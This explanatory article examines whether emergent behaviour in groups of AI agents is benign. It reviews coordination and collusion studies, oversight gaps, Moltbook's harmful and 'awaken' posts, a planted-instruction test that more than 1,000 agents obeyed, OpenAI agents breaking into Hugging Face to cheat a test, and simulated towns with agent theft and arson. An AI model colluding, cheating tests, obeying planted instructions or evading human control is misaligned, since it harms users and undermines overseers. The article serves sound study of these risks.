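# Is emergent behaviour in groups of AI agents benign, or can it become harmful when no one oversees the group?

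## What is emergent behaviour in a group of AI agents, and when is nobody overseeing it?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that runs in a loop with tools so that it can take many steps towards a goal by itself. Companies now run agents in groups of dozens, hundreds and occasionally a thousand or more. The agents read one another's messages and build on one another's work, which produces patterns that nobody designed, such as shared conventions, a division of labour and sometimes cheating. Researchers call these patterns emergent behaviour. People disagree about whether emergent behaviour is benign and whether it stays benign when nobody oversees the group, partly because they use the same words for different things.

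### How agents come to affect one another

A chatbot stops after answering a prompt, whereas an agent keeps working on its task. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on its task, acts using its tools, observes the result and starts again. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions, such as running a command, and returns the results to the model. The harness may also pause for a person's approval, and the agent does more on its own when there are fewer of these pauses.

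A group of agents is a multi-agent system once the agents can affect what the others do or know, even if nobody intended it. They can do this through messages, but Reid and colleagues also count a shared file system, where one agent edits a file and another later reads it and acts on what it finds. Assistants that work for different employees of the same firm can interact through a shared calendar or codebase, although nobody connected them. In a market, two sellers' programs can interact without exchanging messages when one cuts a price and the other responds.

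Sharing a server can be enough for a group of agents to cause problems. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that when Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, put about 100 agents on one machine, the agents used up its memory, disk space or processor time so often that staff had to stop or restart more than half of the runs.

The members of a group are often copies of one model because of the cost of training. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that training a leading model is very expensive but duplicating it is easy, so a developer can spread the expense over millions of running copies. Each copy works from its own context (the instructions and results it has been given), so two copies with different tasks behave as two distinct agents. But Reid and colleagues warn that one flaw in their common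 design can appear in every copy at once, a risk with no parallel in a workforce of people who think independently.

In its largest published example of such a group, Anthropic gave 1,000 agents, all running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, the job of writing a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One agent was the lead and 999 were helpers. Each had its own virtual machine, and they communicated only through a code repository and a database, where they claimed tasks, left notes for one another and logged finished work. They completed the proof in 28.7 hours. Groups like this are not yet typical. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian firms in 2026 and found that few connected their agents on purpose, except in coding tools that start extra agents to work on parts of a job in parallel.

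### What counts as emergent

The footpaths that people wear across a park lawn are a good model of emergence, and Moussaid, Garnier and colleagues (2010), in *Collective information processing and pattern formation in swarms, flocks and crowds*, explain how they form. The walkers do not cooperate. Each wants a short, comfortable walk from their own starting point to their own destination. Every walker tramples the grass a little, and the next one, who prefers trodden ground, turns slightly towards the flattened strip and flattens it further. Grass grows back over routes that few people use. Over time, this produces a network of curved paths that is a compromise between all the direct routes. No walker planned the network or can see all of it. Helbing and Keltsch, in *Modelling the Evolution of Human Trail Systems*, reproduced many features of real trail networks in a computer model built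 on this feedback between walkers and ground.

Hammond and colleagues define emergent behaviours as those that a whole exhibits but none of its interacting parts exhibits individually. They exclude mere accumulation, so a thousand agents sending one email each would not count. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) acknowledge in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that scientists have no single accepted definition, but they propose a minimum requirement that the whole allow a new and shorter description that still predicts what it will do. A map of the trails walkers have made meets this test, because it predicts where the next walker will go without any record of the previous ones. For AI agents, a workable definition is a pattern in the group that arises from the agents' interactions and that no one programmed or ordered.

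Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn the idea into a formula. Let F be a specification, meaning a test that behaviour either passes or fails. Let π₁ to πₙ be the ways in which n agents behave singly, and π the way in which they behave together. The group has an emergent property when

F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(πₙ)

The inequality means that testing the group as a whole gives a different verdict from testing each agent alone and requiring all of them to pass. In one of their simulations, two agents start on opposite sides of a doorway, at equal distances from it, and each has a target in the other's room. Each takes the shortest route, they reach the doorway at the same moment, and neither ever gets through, although neither route is faulty by itself. The inequality also holds when a group passes a test that some of its members would fail alone,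 so emergence is not bad by definition.

Behaviour that somebody designed is not emergent, even if a thousand agents carry it out. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates the question of how well agents perform in a structure that people have assigned from the question of what structure arises when people assign none. Real groups tend to combine assigned and emergent structure. In the Fermat experiment, Anthropic ordered the hierarchy of lead and helpers and supplied the database, but the agents worked out the rest of their organisation without guidance.

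A surprising ability in a single model is not emergent in this sense either, although it is often called that. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. These results compare single models of different sizes. They involve no interaction between agents, and we can learn little from them about what a group will do.

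Agents coordinate when they adjust their actions in response to one another, whether the result is good or bad. They can do this without talking. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of agents play a guessing game with no communication and only minimal feedback about the group. Under plain instructions, the agents' moves were linked over time but showed little alignment towards the goal. When Riedl gave each agent a persona and told it to think about what the others might do, the agents developed stable differences in behaviour and began to complement one another. So whoever writes the prompts can push a group towards coordination without dictating its form.

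Collusion is coordination that breaks a rule or works against the people the agents are meant to serve. In law and economics the word usually implies secrecy and often a plan. Hammond and colleagues note that it may be hard to say that simple trading programs intend to collude, and that programs can learn to collude because it is profitable, even when their developers did not want them to. When Reid and colleagues write that agents "negotiate" or "collude", they mean a pattern of behaviour and its effects, and do not imply that the agents understand or intend anything as a person would. The same caution applies to much of the vocabulary in this field.

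### Intent and effect

"Benign" and "harmful" describe effects. "Malicious" describes an intention to harm. The two vary independently, which gives four kinds of case.

| | No harm done | Harm done |
|---|---|---|
| **No one intends harm** | Two pricing bots on Amazon drive a biology textbook to $24 million | Pricing programs at petrol stations learn to keep prices high, and drivers pay more |
| **Someone intends harm** | Bots flood a website with requests, and its defences hold | Bots flood a website with requests and knock it offline |

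Both cases in the top row are real, and Hammond and colleagues describe them. In 2011 two simple bots kept resetting the price of the textbook in response to each other until it reached its absurd level. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing programs widely in 2017, and adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors, which is strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude. The mechanism is much the same in both cases, since a program reacts to a price that another program has just set, but people ended up paying the higher prices only in the petrol case.

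Much of the argument about AI agents confuses what the agents intended (the rows of this table) with whether they did harm (the columns). Someone who says the agents meant no harm has placed a case in the top row but hasn't said whether anyone got hurt, and someone who lists the damage hasn't shown that the agents wanted it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without permission in the summer of 2026, the company took the break-in for an attempt to cheat on a test, according to a statement quoted in *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack* (Ananthaswamy, 2026). That motive is neither innocent nor a wish to do damage, so "malicious or not" is a poor question to ask about it.

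Emergence is not inherently benign or harmful. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) calls it "an uncontrollable risk for any complex system", which is too sweeping, since the footpaths that walkers wear into a park are tolerable and a planner can pave them. But self-organisation can also be harmful. Moussaid and colleagues say the same general kind produces traffic jams and the crush at an exit when a crowd flees. A classification that Altmann and colleagues borrow puts the foraging of ant colonies and the crashes of stock markets in one type, because both run on simple feedback.

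### Four ways to lack oversight

Oversight of a group requires that someone can see the interactions between the agents, is looking in time, and has the power to stop them. Anthropic tried to provide this in the Fermat experiment. The agents' sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) had no internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. Few groups get so much attention, and "nobody is overseeing it" can mean any of four things:

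- Nobody is watching. A man leaves his personal agent to run errands online overnight, and it deals with other people's agents until he wakes up.
- People watch each agent but not the interactions. Each bookseller confirms that its own bot follows its pricing rule, and neither looks at the loop that the two bots form.
- Records exist, but nobody reads them in time. Trading programs log every order, and their owners open the logs after the market has fallen.
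- No single party has authority over all the agents. Agents from five companies meet on the open internet, and each company can switch off only its own.

Watching agents one at a time is close to standard practice because, as Hammond and colleagues observe, developers build and test their systems in isolation. The formula above shows that this is not enough for a group.

Records of what agents do are useless to overseers when the agents act too fast for people to follow. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while automated traders reacted to one another faster than their human overseers could. Later studies concluded that the programs did not start the crash but contributed to it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) makes the broader point that present institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough.

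An overseer may lack the authority to intervene, and closer monitoring does not solve that problem. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by who governs them. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent and can intervene anywhere. In others, several organisations submit to shared rules, and each gives up some of its control. Open environments have no central authority, so a firm may be unable to stop an outside agent that its own agent is talking to, however closely it monitors the exchange. The other three gaps can occur within a single company that has the authority to intervene but does not notice that it should.

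### The two claims

Some argue that emergent coordination is not inherently malicious. They can point to AgentVerse, a system of cooperating expert agents cited in the survey *Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), in which agents spontaneously helped one another and teams outperformed agents working alone. Others argue that an unwatched group can do harm, escape control and leave no one answerable. Anthropic's researchers give a mild version of this concern, that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into outcomes nobody wants. Morris (2026) is more alarmed, and suggests in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that rogue agents may be forming tribes. Some theorists even ask whether a group could acquire goals of its own.

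These two claims can both be true, because the first concerns intention and the second concerns effects under a particular condition. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence against the other. The second claim combines three separate claims, about harm, loss of control and accountability, and any of them could be false while the others are true. Harm can occur while people remain fully in control. Loss of control is worse, because the people responsible can no longer correct or stop what the agents do. Whether anyone is answerable depends first on attribution, which means establishing which agent did something and which person or organisation was behind it. It then depends on accountability, which requires an identifiable party who must answer for the outcome and bear its consequences. With a single agent, attribution is mostly a matter of keeping good records. In a group, Reid and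 colleagues warn, there may be no single point of failure to find in the records.

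## Why might emergent coordination be harmless in itself?

The argument for the benign view has three premises. The word "emergent" describes how a pattern arose, not its purpose. The process that can produce bad patterns also produces useful ones, such as shared conventions and divisions of labour. And the agents in a group typically don't intend to harm anyone. If all three are true, unplanned coordination, like a traffic jam, isn't malicious in itself.

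Few people defend the whole argument. The claim about purpose comes from economics, and the best evidence that agents can develop useful conventions comes from experiments with a simple naming game. Most people who make the point about intentions still warn about groups of agents.

### Order that nobody designed

In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, the economist Friedrich Hayek distinguished orders that someone makes from orders that grow. By "order" he meant a state of affairs in which knowing one part lets us form correct expectations about the rest. An army drawn up for battle is a made order, because a commander positioned the soldiers. Iron filings on paper above a magnet form a grown order. Each filing reacts to the magnet and to its neighbours, and we can predict the general shape of the chains but not the position of any single filing. Hayek thought that language, morals and markets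 grew similarly, from the actions of many people who weren't trying to create them.

Hayek concluded that a grown order, unlike a battle line that serves its commander's purpose, "cannot legitimately be said to have a particular purpose" because it has no maker, however useful it is to the people who live in it. He also objected to calling a society "guilty" of something, because that treats the society as a person. By the same reasoning, it is a mistake to call a pattern in a group of agents "malicious".

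This is sound, but it leaves open whether the pattern is a good one, and Hayek did not think spontaneous orders were automatically good. If people attacked or fled from everyone they met, their behaviour would be perfectly regular, but they would have no society. Most people prefer a larger income to a smaller one, which gives a market some kind of order, but Hayek held that this order is beneficial only if people also follow conventional rules, such as those of morals and law. Someone has to enforce some of these rules, since each person would gain by ignoring them. In a shorter essay, *Kinds of Order in Society*, reprinted in 1981, Hayek added that enforcement requires an organisation, which is a deliberately made order.

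### The naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether agents built on large language models (LLMs) can develop conventions without a central institution. In the main version of their game, a group consists of 24 copies of one model. In each round, the software picks two agents at random and shows them the same ten letters, shuffled separately for each agent. Each agent then picks a letter. Each gains 100 points if their letters match and loses 50 if they differ.

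Each agent's prompt lists its picks, its partners' picks and the points from its last five games. The prompt describes a game between two players and never mentions a group. No agent coordinates the others, and nobody rewards the group for reaching a consensus.

Matches are rare at first, but then one letter takes over until every agent picks it every time. Three of the four models reached this point by "population round" 15, while the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. If a round has as many pairings as agents, as in the team's later work, 15 rounds is about 360 pairings, or 30 games per agent. Groups of 200 agents also converged, in a similar number of rounds, and so did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

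We can follow the process by hand with only two names, Q and M, because the researchers measured how often an agent running Llama 3.1 picks each name after a given history. With no history, it picks Q 49.2 per cent of the time and M 50.8 per cent. Suppose that by chance agents 1 and 2 pick different names in their first game while agents 3 and 4 both pick M, and that every agent then makes its most likely pick.

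| Pairing | Picks | Points each | Most likely next picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | Q and M | −50 | Agent 1: M (95.1%); agent 2: Q (99.5%) |
| Agents 3 and 4 | M and M | +100 | Both: M (99.0%) |
| Agents 1 and 3 | M and M | +100 | Agent 1: M (100.0%); agent 3: M (99.9%) |
| Agents 2 and 4 | Q and M | −50 | Agent 2: M (84.8%); agent 4: Q (84.1%) |

An agent almost always repeats its pick after a match and almost always switches to its partner's pick after a first mismatch. If agents 1 and 2 had played each other again straight away, they would most likely have swapped names and mismatched again, so they need new partners to break the deadlock. After four pairings, three of the four agents will probably pick M next, although no agent was trying to spread it. Agent 4 will probably pick Q, but its next partner will be one of those three.

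The naming game is good evidence that a useful convention can arise without a leader. Anthropic's Fermat experiment, in which agents worked out much of their own organisation, suggests that a division of labour can too. But the naming game is a very easy test, because both players want to match, any name will do, and neither can gain by cheating.

### A preference that no single agent has

Even in this friendly setting, the groups behaved in a way that tests of single agents would not have predicted. Agents with no history showed no significant preference between Q and M, yet all 40 groups running Llama 3.1 settled on M. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, and they traced it to how agents react to particular histories. After failing to match its partner twice, an agent whose last partner picked M picks M next 84.8 per cent of the time, while an agent whose last partner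 picked Q picks Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. This asymmetry affects choices only once agents have met others, and then its effect grows.

To test how firmly a convention holds, the researchers also started with groups in which every agent remembered only one name and added "committed" agents that always picked the other name.

| Model | Groups settling on M / on Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
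|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 / 0 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 / 0 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 / 14 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 36 / 4 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The threshold of zero means that a Llama 3.1 group that starts out agreeing on Q abandons it without any outside push. In experiments with people, the threshold was about a quarter of the group. For these agents it ranged from zero to two thirds, depending on the model and the name, so a convention that looks settled may be very easy to overturn. Anyone who holds the benign view needs to take this seriously, because someone who intends harm could plant the committed agents.

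### Did the agents work it out or remember it?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that anything emerged. Language models were trained on the literature on coordination games, so the agents may have been reproducing known results, and the data would look the same either way. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each. Most identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful pick, and many also predicted convergence. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation narrows an agent's stock of words to the last one that matched, which mechanically makes further matches more likely.

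*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the original team, reports that when models were asked whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, they always answered one opponent. The models also recommended sticking with the first name that succeeded, which would hinder consensus because different pairs start with different names. Memorised theory can't easily explain why a committed minority succeeds, or why Llama 3.1 groups drop a convention that is working.

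The reply is convincing about which name wins and about the reversals, but weaker on the basic tendency to converge. An independent test by Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, is more informative on that point. Bin Tareaf ran twelve models through five social experiments, for a total of 9,115 runs, and rated only convention formation as a robust finding. At first the agents seemed to agree only because they all favoured the same names from the start. When he gave each agent the list in a different order, agents in seven of eight models still reached a convention, though they took one and a half to two and a half times as long. Agents in the eighth model no longer reached one reliably. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the beginning, so list order can't explain their result.

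Agents may also stop converging before they all share a single convention. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) placed agents in networks. Within about 200 rounds, the typical run was down to three conventions or fewer, but only a minority of runs had reached a single one by then.

Whether agents improvise a convention or partly recall how to form one matters little for harm, since the group ends up with the convention either way, but it matters more for prediction. If the agents are drawing on what people have written about coordination games, their good behaviour in those games is weaker evidence of how they will behave in situations nobody has written about.

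### Settling on a bad convention

A group's preference for the letter M over Q harms no one. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), three of whom ran the original naming game, replaced the letters with eleven pairs of socially significant words, such as "her" and "his" or "straight" and "gay", and tested them on four models. Interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed a preference that single agents already had, and sometimes created one where they had none. For "her" and "his", single agents had nearly identical leanings across all four models, but groups running Qwen and Phi converged on "her", while groups running GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 converged on "his".

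The size of the group also changed the result. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", and the preference flipped only in groups of six or more. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63 per cent in the smallest groups shown to 100 per cent in the largest. The outcome stopped varying above a threshold size, which was two agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another.

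To study groups this large, Flint and colleagues recorded each model's probabilities for every possible memory and simulated the games from those. They also derived an equation for an infinitely large group:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i moves to state k after playing an agent with memory j. The double sum counts the agents entering state k, and −xₖ counts those leaving it, since every game gives a player a new memory. The equation has no term for chance. A few chance matches early on can decide which word wins in a small group, but in a very large one chance averages out and the model's small asymmetries decide the outcome.

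Someone who has the model's probabilities can calculate where a large group will settle before deploying it, which gives the benign view some support. But if the convention is bad, a large group will reach it every time. "Collective misalignment" is a strong name for a preference between two words in a game, and the experiment covered only copies of one model choosing between two options. Still, the same mechanism could do damage elsewhere. If agents that screen job applications got credit for agreeing with one another, they might settle on always favouring one of two equally qualified groups of applicants, and a test of any one agent could show no bias.

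Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, applies this to commerce. People authorise their own agents to bargain, but no one authorises the standard terms that emerge from thousands of bargains, which everyone's agents then have to work within.

### What the agents intend

Baronchelli also gives one of the clearest statements of the premise about intentions. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he wrote in *AI: the swarm is here* (2026), "This was not an awakening. It was coordination." He argues that a group can remember, learn and solve problems without a central mind or a commander, as long as its members can pass useful information to one another. Campbell and Knight (2026), of the AI company Scale AI, similarly argue that the agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, can together produce something like a flood of misinformation without any single agent doing anything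 wrong.

None of these writers concludes that such groups are safe. Campbell and Knight conclude that intent is often the wrong thing to look at, since even agents that are each trying to be helpful can still destabilise the system they share.

The premise holds only as a generalisation. In a note on their prompts, Flint Ashery and colleagues report that agents often treated their partner as an opponent, and sometimes accepted a loss to lower the partner's score. The rules gave both players the same payoff, so this hostility was pointless. It may simply reflect the many competitive games in the models' training data. Still, it happened in a game designed for partners, so developers can't take friendly behaviour for granted.

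### The boats that turned back

Bariach and Law (2026) make the opposing case in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, published in the magazine *Noema*. They imagine a hundred fishing boats leaving harbour. After a radio warning about whales, ninety turn back and have nothing to sell, while the other ten carry on and return with a catch. Fewer boats may turn back next time. Bariach and Law expect AI agents to face the same choice with no overseer, fines or reputations to consider.

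They call this a digital state of nature, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people with no common power over them would live in constant strife. They call a population of agents an "unruly swarm" if its interactions produce behaviour that nobody can predict by aligning each agent separately, or training it to act on human values. They give two reasons. Well-behaved agents do not necessarily make a well-behaved group, and they will always have to deal with some agents that behave badly.

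A defender of the benign view can accept nearly all of this. Nobody in the parable wants to hurt the fishermen who turned back, and the trouble comes from too little coordination. If the ninety captains agreed to shun anyone who ignored a warning, the ten would lose their advantage. Agents may be able to develop such a rule themselves. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) cites work in which LLM agents evolved "metanorms", under which agents punish those who fail to punish cheats.

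The naming game supports this reply less than it seems to. In all four models, a committed tenth of the group was too small to overturn the stronger convention. But agents in the game lose points when they break a convention, while a captain who ignores the warning makes money, so the result may not apply to the ninety boats.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* also describes the donor game, which is a closer match. Vallinder and Hughes had twelve copies of a model decide over twelve rounds how much to give to one another. The more successful half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, cooperation rose in groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell in groups running GPT-4o, and runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed. These are old models, and newer ones may do better or worse. But the procedure was the same for all three,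 so a rule that protects the ninety boats might emerge in one group and not in another. Someone would have to watch a group to find out whether the rule had emerged there.

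## What have agents done when left largely to themselves?

In early 2026, researchers recorded what several groups of agents did with little supervision. The largest group was on Moltbook, a public social network for agents. The company Emergence AI left agents in simulated towns for two weeks, and a team of academics gave six agents their own email accounts and computers. Most of what the agents did was harmless. Much of the harm came from people who used agents as tools, or from tests that tempted the agents to misbehave, so it is weaker evidence about emergent behaviour than the headlines suggested.

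### A social network for agents

Moltbook works like the discussion site Reddit, except that only agents are supposed to post. Members post in topic communities, comment on one another's posts and vote. A person sets up an agent, usually with a free program called OpenClaw, and writes a file that describes its personality. OpenClaw then wakes the agent at intervals, a process called a heartbeat, and the agent reads the site and decides whether to write something.

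Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied the first nine days, in which 27,269 agents wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. They searched the text for keywords and found that talk of government, trade and religion spread within three to five days. They also counted 13,644 pro-human posts and 646 anti-human ones, a ratio of 21 to one. This is somewhat reassuring, but the two groups together make up only about a tenth of all posts, and a keyword search can't distinguish jokes from threats.

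The institutions that agents created on Moltbook existed mostly in posts. The best known, a religion called Crustafarianism with five tenets and a lobster god called Lorb, had 153 posts and 51 subscribers. Nearly half the communities on the site went silent within an hour of their creation. Only 4.1 per cent of the pairs of agents that interacted replied to each other. No conversation went more than four replies deep, and half the comments were exact copies of a template. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) also found sparse and one-sided interaction in its network analysis. Agents in the naming game settled on a convention because each adjusted to its partners, but most agents on Moltbook hardly had partners to adjust to.

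They rarely worked together either. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, searched three weeks of data from 90,704 agents for collaborations, which they defined as technical threads with at least three agents and five comments that lasted half an hour or more. Only 164 of 60,045 technical threads qualified. Yee and Koh then gave each one a quality score between 0 and 1:

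Q = 0.3 × code + 0.3 × comment quality + 0.2 × tests + 0.2 × valid syntax

Yee and Koh counted a score of at least 0.5 as a success, and 11 of the collaborations (6.7 per cent) reached it. On average, the collaborations scored well below similar threads with a single agent. Yee and Koh acknowledge that harder problems may attract more agents, which would make collaboration look worse than it is. Their formula is also harsh, because a thread that solves a problem in plain words can score at most 0.3 and therefore fails. So agents on Moltbook seldom wrote software together, though they may have been able to. Anthropic's Fermat agents wrote software together on a large scale once they had a common task and a shared database.

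### Dangerous posts and the replies to them

The most quoted figure about harm on Moltbook comes from *When Agents Talk*, a study by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026). 10a Labs used a language model to sort 228,684 posts from the site's first seventeen days, and the model classed 18.28 per cent of them as harmful in some way. The essay *No Agent's Land* reprints the study with a commentary.

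| Class | What it covers | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Ordinary discussion | 186,891 | 81.72% |
| Manipulative | Fear appeals, flattery, demands for obedience, anti-human rhetoric | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Toxic | Insults, harassment, hate speech | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Malicious | Scams, theft of passwords and keys, harmful commands | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Flagged but not sorted | | 513 | 0.22% |

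Most of the 18.28 per cent is in the manipulative class, where human reviewers disagreed with the model most often and where 10a Labs warns that the count may be too high. A few accounts also inflated the total. On 31 January two of them, probably controlled by one person, posted 7,179 spam messages, 4,999 of them in one minute. If the model flagged all of these, they make up about a sixth of the harmful posts.

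The malicious class is smaller, but its labels are more reliable because a security expert checked them by hand. Some of these posts told agents to download and run unknown software. Others offered free access to a model through a stranger's server, which could then record everything the agent sent. They often appeared in ordinary discussions about tools, so an agent looking for help might well come across them.

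Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, compared how other agents replied to posts with and without instructions. They found instructions in 18.4 per cent of 39,026 posts. This is close to the 10a Labs figure only by coincidence, because they counted any post that contained even one word such as "run", "use" or "should". Replies to posts with instructions more often included warnings such as "unsafe" or "don't do this", and hostile replies were rare. Manik and Wang see this as the beginnings of self-regulation. They may be right, but a post that gives agents sensible security advice also contains instructions, and a reply that agrees with it may well include the word "unsafe". Their data also include only 5,712 comments, so at least 85 per cent of the posts had no recorded reply.

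Zhang and colleagues looked specifically at replies to posts they had flagged as attacks. Of these replies, 17 per cent discussed the attack as an interesting philosophical idea, 7.5 per cent warned others or reported the post, and 4.9 per cent went along with it.

None of these teams could see whether an agent then did something harmful on its owner's computer. A test described in Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* suggests that some would have. The security researchers posted content containing a harmless request, and more than 1,000 agent installations around the world acted on it in less than a week.

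### Who was posting?

Much of this behaviour, good or bad, is hard to attribute to the agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. It showed about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, or roughly 88 agents each. Anyone who copied an agent's key from the database could post under its name.

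Li tried to separate human-steered agents from autonomous ones by their timing. An agent that runs on its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while one whose owner keeps stepping in should post in bursts. The measure is the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an agent's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

Suppose one agent posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, and another after gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours. Both agents average 4 hours between posts, but the standard deviations are about 0.6 and 6 hours. Dividing these by the average gives coefficients of variation (CoVs) of about 0.16 and 1.5. Li classified agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3 per cent as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced, and the rest fell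 in between. The other 82 per cent of authors had posted too little to classify.

Li then looked for the first account to post about each of six things that had made Moltbook famous. Crustafarianism, cryptocurrency promotion and claims of consciousness all began with irregular posters. Anti-human manifestos began with an account in the middle range. Li couldn't classify the first accounts to mention a secret language or to write about "my human", though the phrase "my human" appears in the instructions Moltbook gave agents.

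Li says that no viral phenomenon came from a clearly autonomous agent, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Li could classify only four of the six first posters, and only 15.3 per cent of classifiable agents counted as autonomous. Four classifiable agents picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

Moltbook's shutdown after the security breach provided another test. The site was offline for 44 hours by Li's count, and owners then had to log their agents in again. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43 per cent of all posts before the shutdown to 0.06 per cent afterwards, which suggests that people had been driving them, although a passing fad could also explain the drop. Li gives conflicting accounts of who came back first, writing in one passage that irregular posters made up 87.7 per cent of those posting in the first six hours, and in another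 that regular posters resumed before human operators returned.

Regular timing doesn't prove autonomy, because a spammer's script posts at least as regularly as an agent. By Li's measure, autonomous agents dominated a cluster of posts about minting a digital token called CLAW, but Zhang and colleagues found the same CLAW message 2,411 times under 136 names and treated it as a coordinated campaign.

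Li's evidence of bot farming is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments in the data, nearly all on one day. When several of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Three of these accounts, EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan, also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' data. Those posts urged agents to "awaken" and break free of human control.

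Zhang and colleagues took those scores as a sign that the site rewards attacks. But the top score, 730,718, is about 27 times the number of agents in their data, and another post on the site included working code to exploit a flaw in the voting system. Fake votes would explain the scores at least as well as enthusiasm among agents. There is no good evidence that Moltbook's agents came up with the religion or the manifestos without human help.

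### Five simulated towns

Emergence AI's experiment avoids this problem because no outsider could post in an agent's name. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in each of five copies of a simulated town and ran the towns for 15 days. Each agent had a role, such as scientist or conflict mediator, and more than 120 tools for actions such as sending messages, voting, stealing and setting fire to buildings. Each agent constantly lost energy, needed credits to recharge, and died if its energy reached zero. The agents could pass laws if 70 per cent agreed. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

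The rules and starting conditions were the same everywhere, but the outcomes differed. The crime figures below come from Emergence AI's own report, *Emergence World*.

| Town | Punches, thefts and arson | Agents alive at the end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | Agents voted on 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | Crime was still rising when the run stopped |
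| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | Every agent died within about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | Every agent died within seven days, and none had ever voted |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | Crime levelled off when seven agents had died |

The Claude town is a good example of benign emergence. On the first day, its agents passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public claims must be testable. The GPT-5-mini town shows that a low crime rate doesn't make a group safe. Its agents committed almost no crimes, but they all died because they failed to keep themselves supplied with energy.

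The designers made crime tempting. Every agent's instructions mentioned punching and intimidation as ways to gain influence, though they also said that violence is criminal. The conflict mediator's role called for "physical confrontations", and the intelligence specialist's included the advice "Take what you can". The 683 crimes in the Gemini town therefore don't show how often agents turn to crime unprompted. But the Claude agents had the same instructions and committed no crimes, so the choice of model mattered a great deal.

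The mixed town is more useful for understanding groups because it shows how the same models behave in different company. Grok agents broke explicit rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions when they lived only with other Grok agents, but in 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. The rate for Gemini agents fell from 5.3 to 4.2 per cent. Claude agents went from zero violations to three in 8,168 actions. One agent, Kade, committed all three after a Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home twice. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

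Emergence AI concludes from this that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, but three acts of retaliation by one agent are weak evidence for that. The tenfold fall among Grok agents is a much larger effect and suggests that calmer peers can restrain an agent. However, it comes from only three Grok agents, who held three of the ten roles that Grok agents filled in a town of their own.

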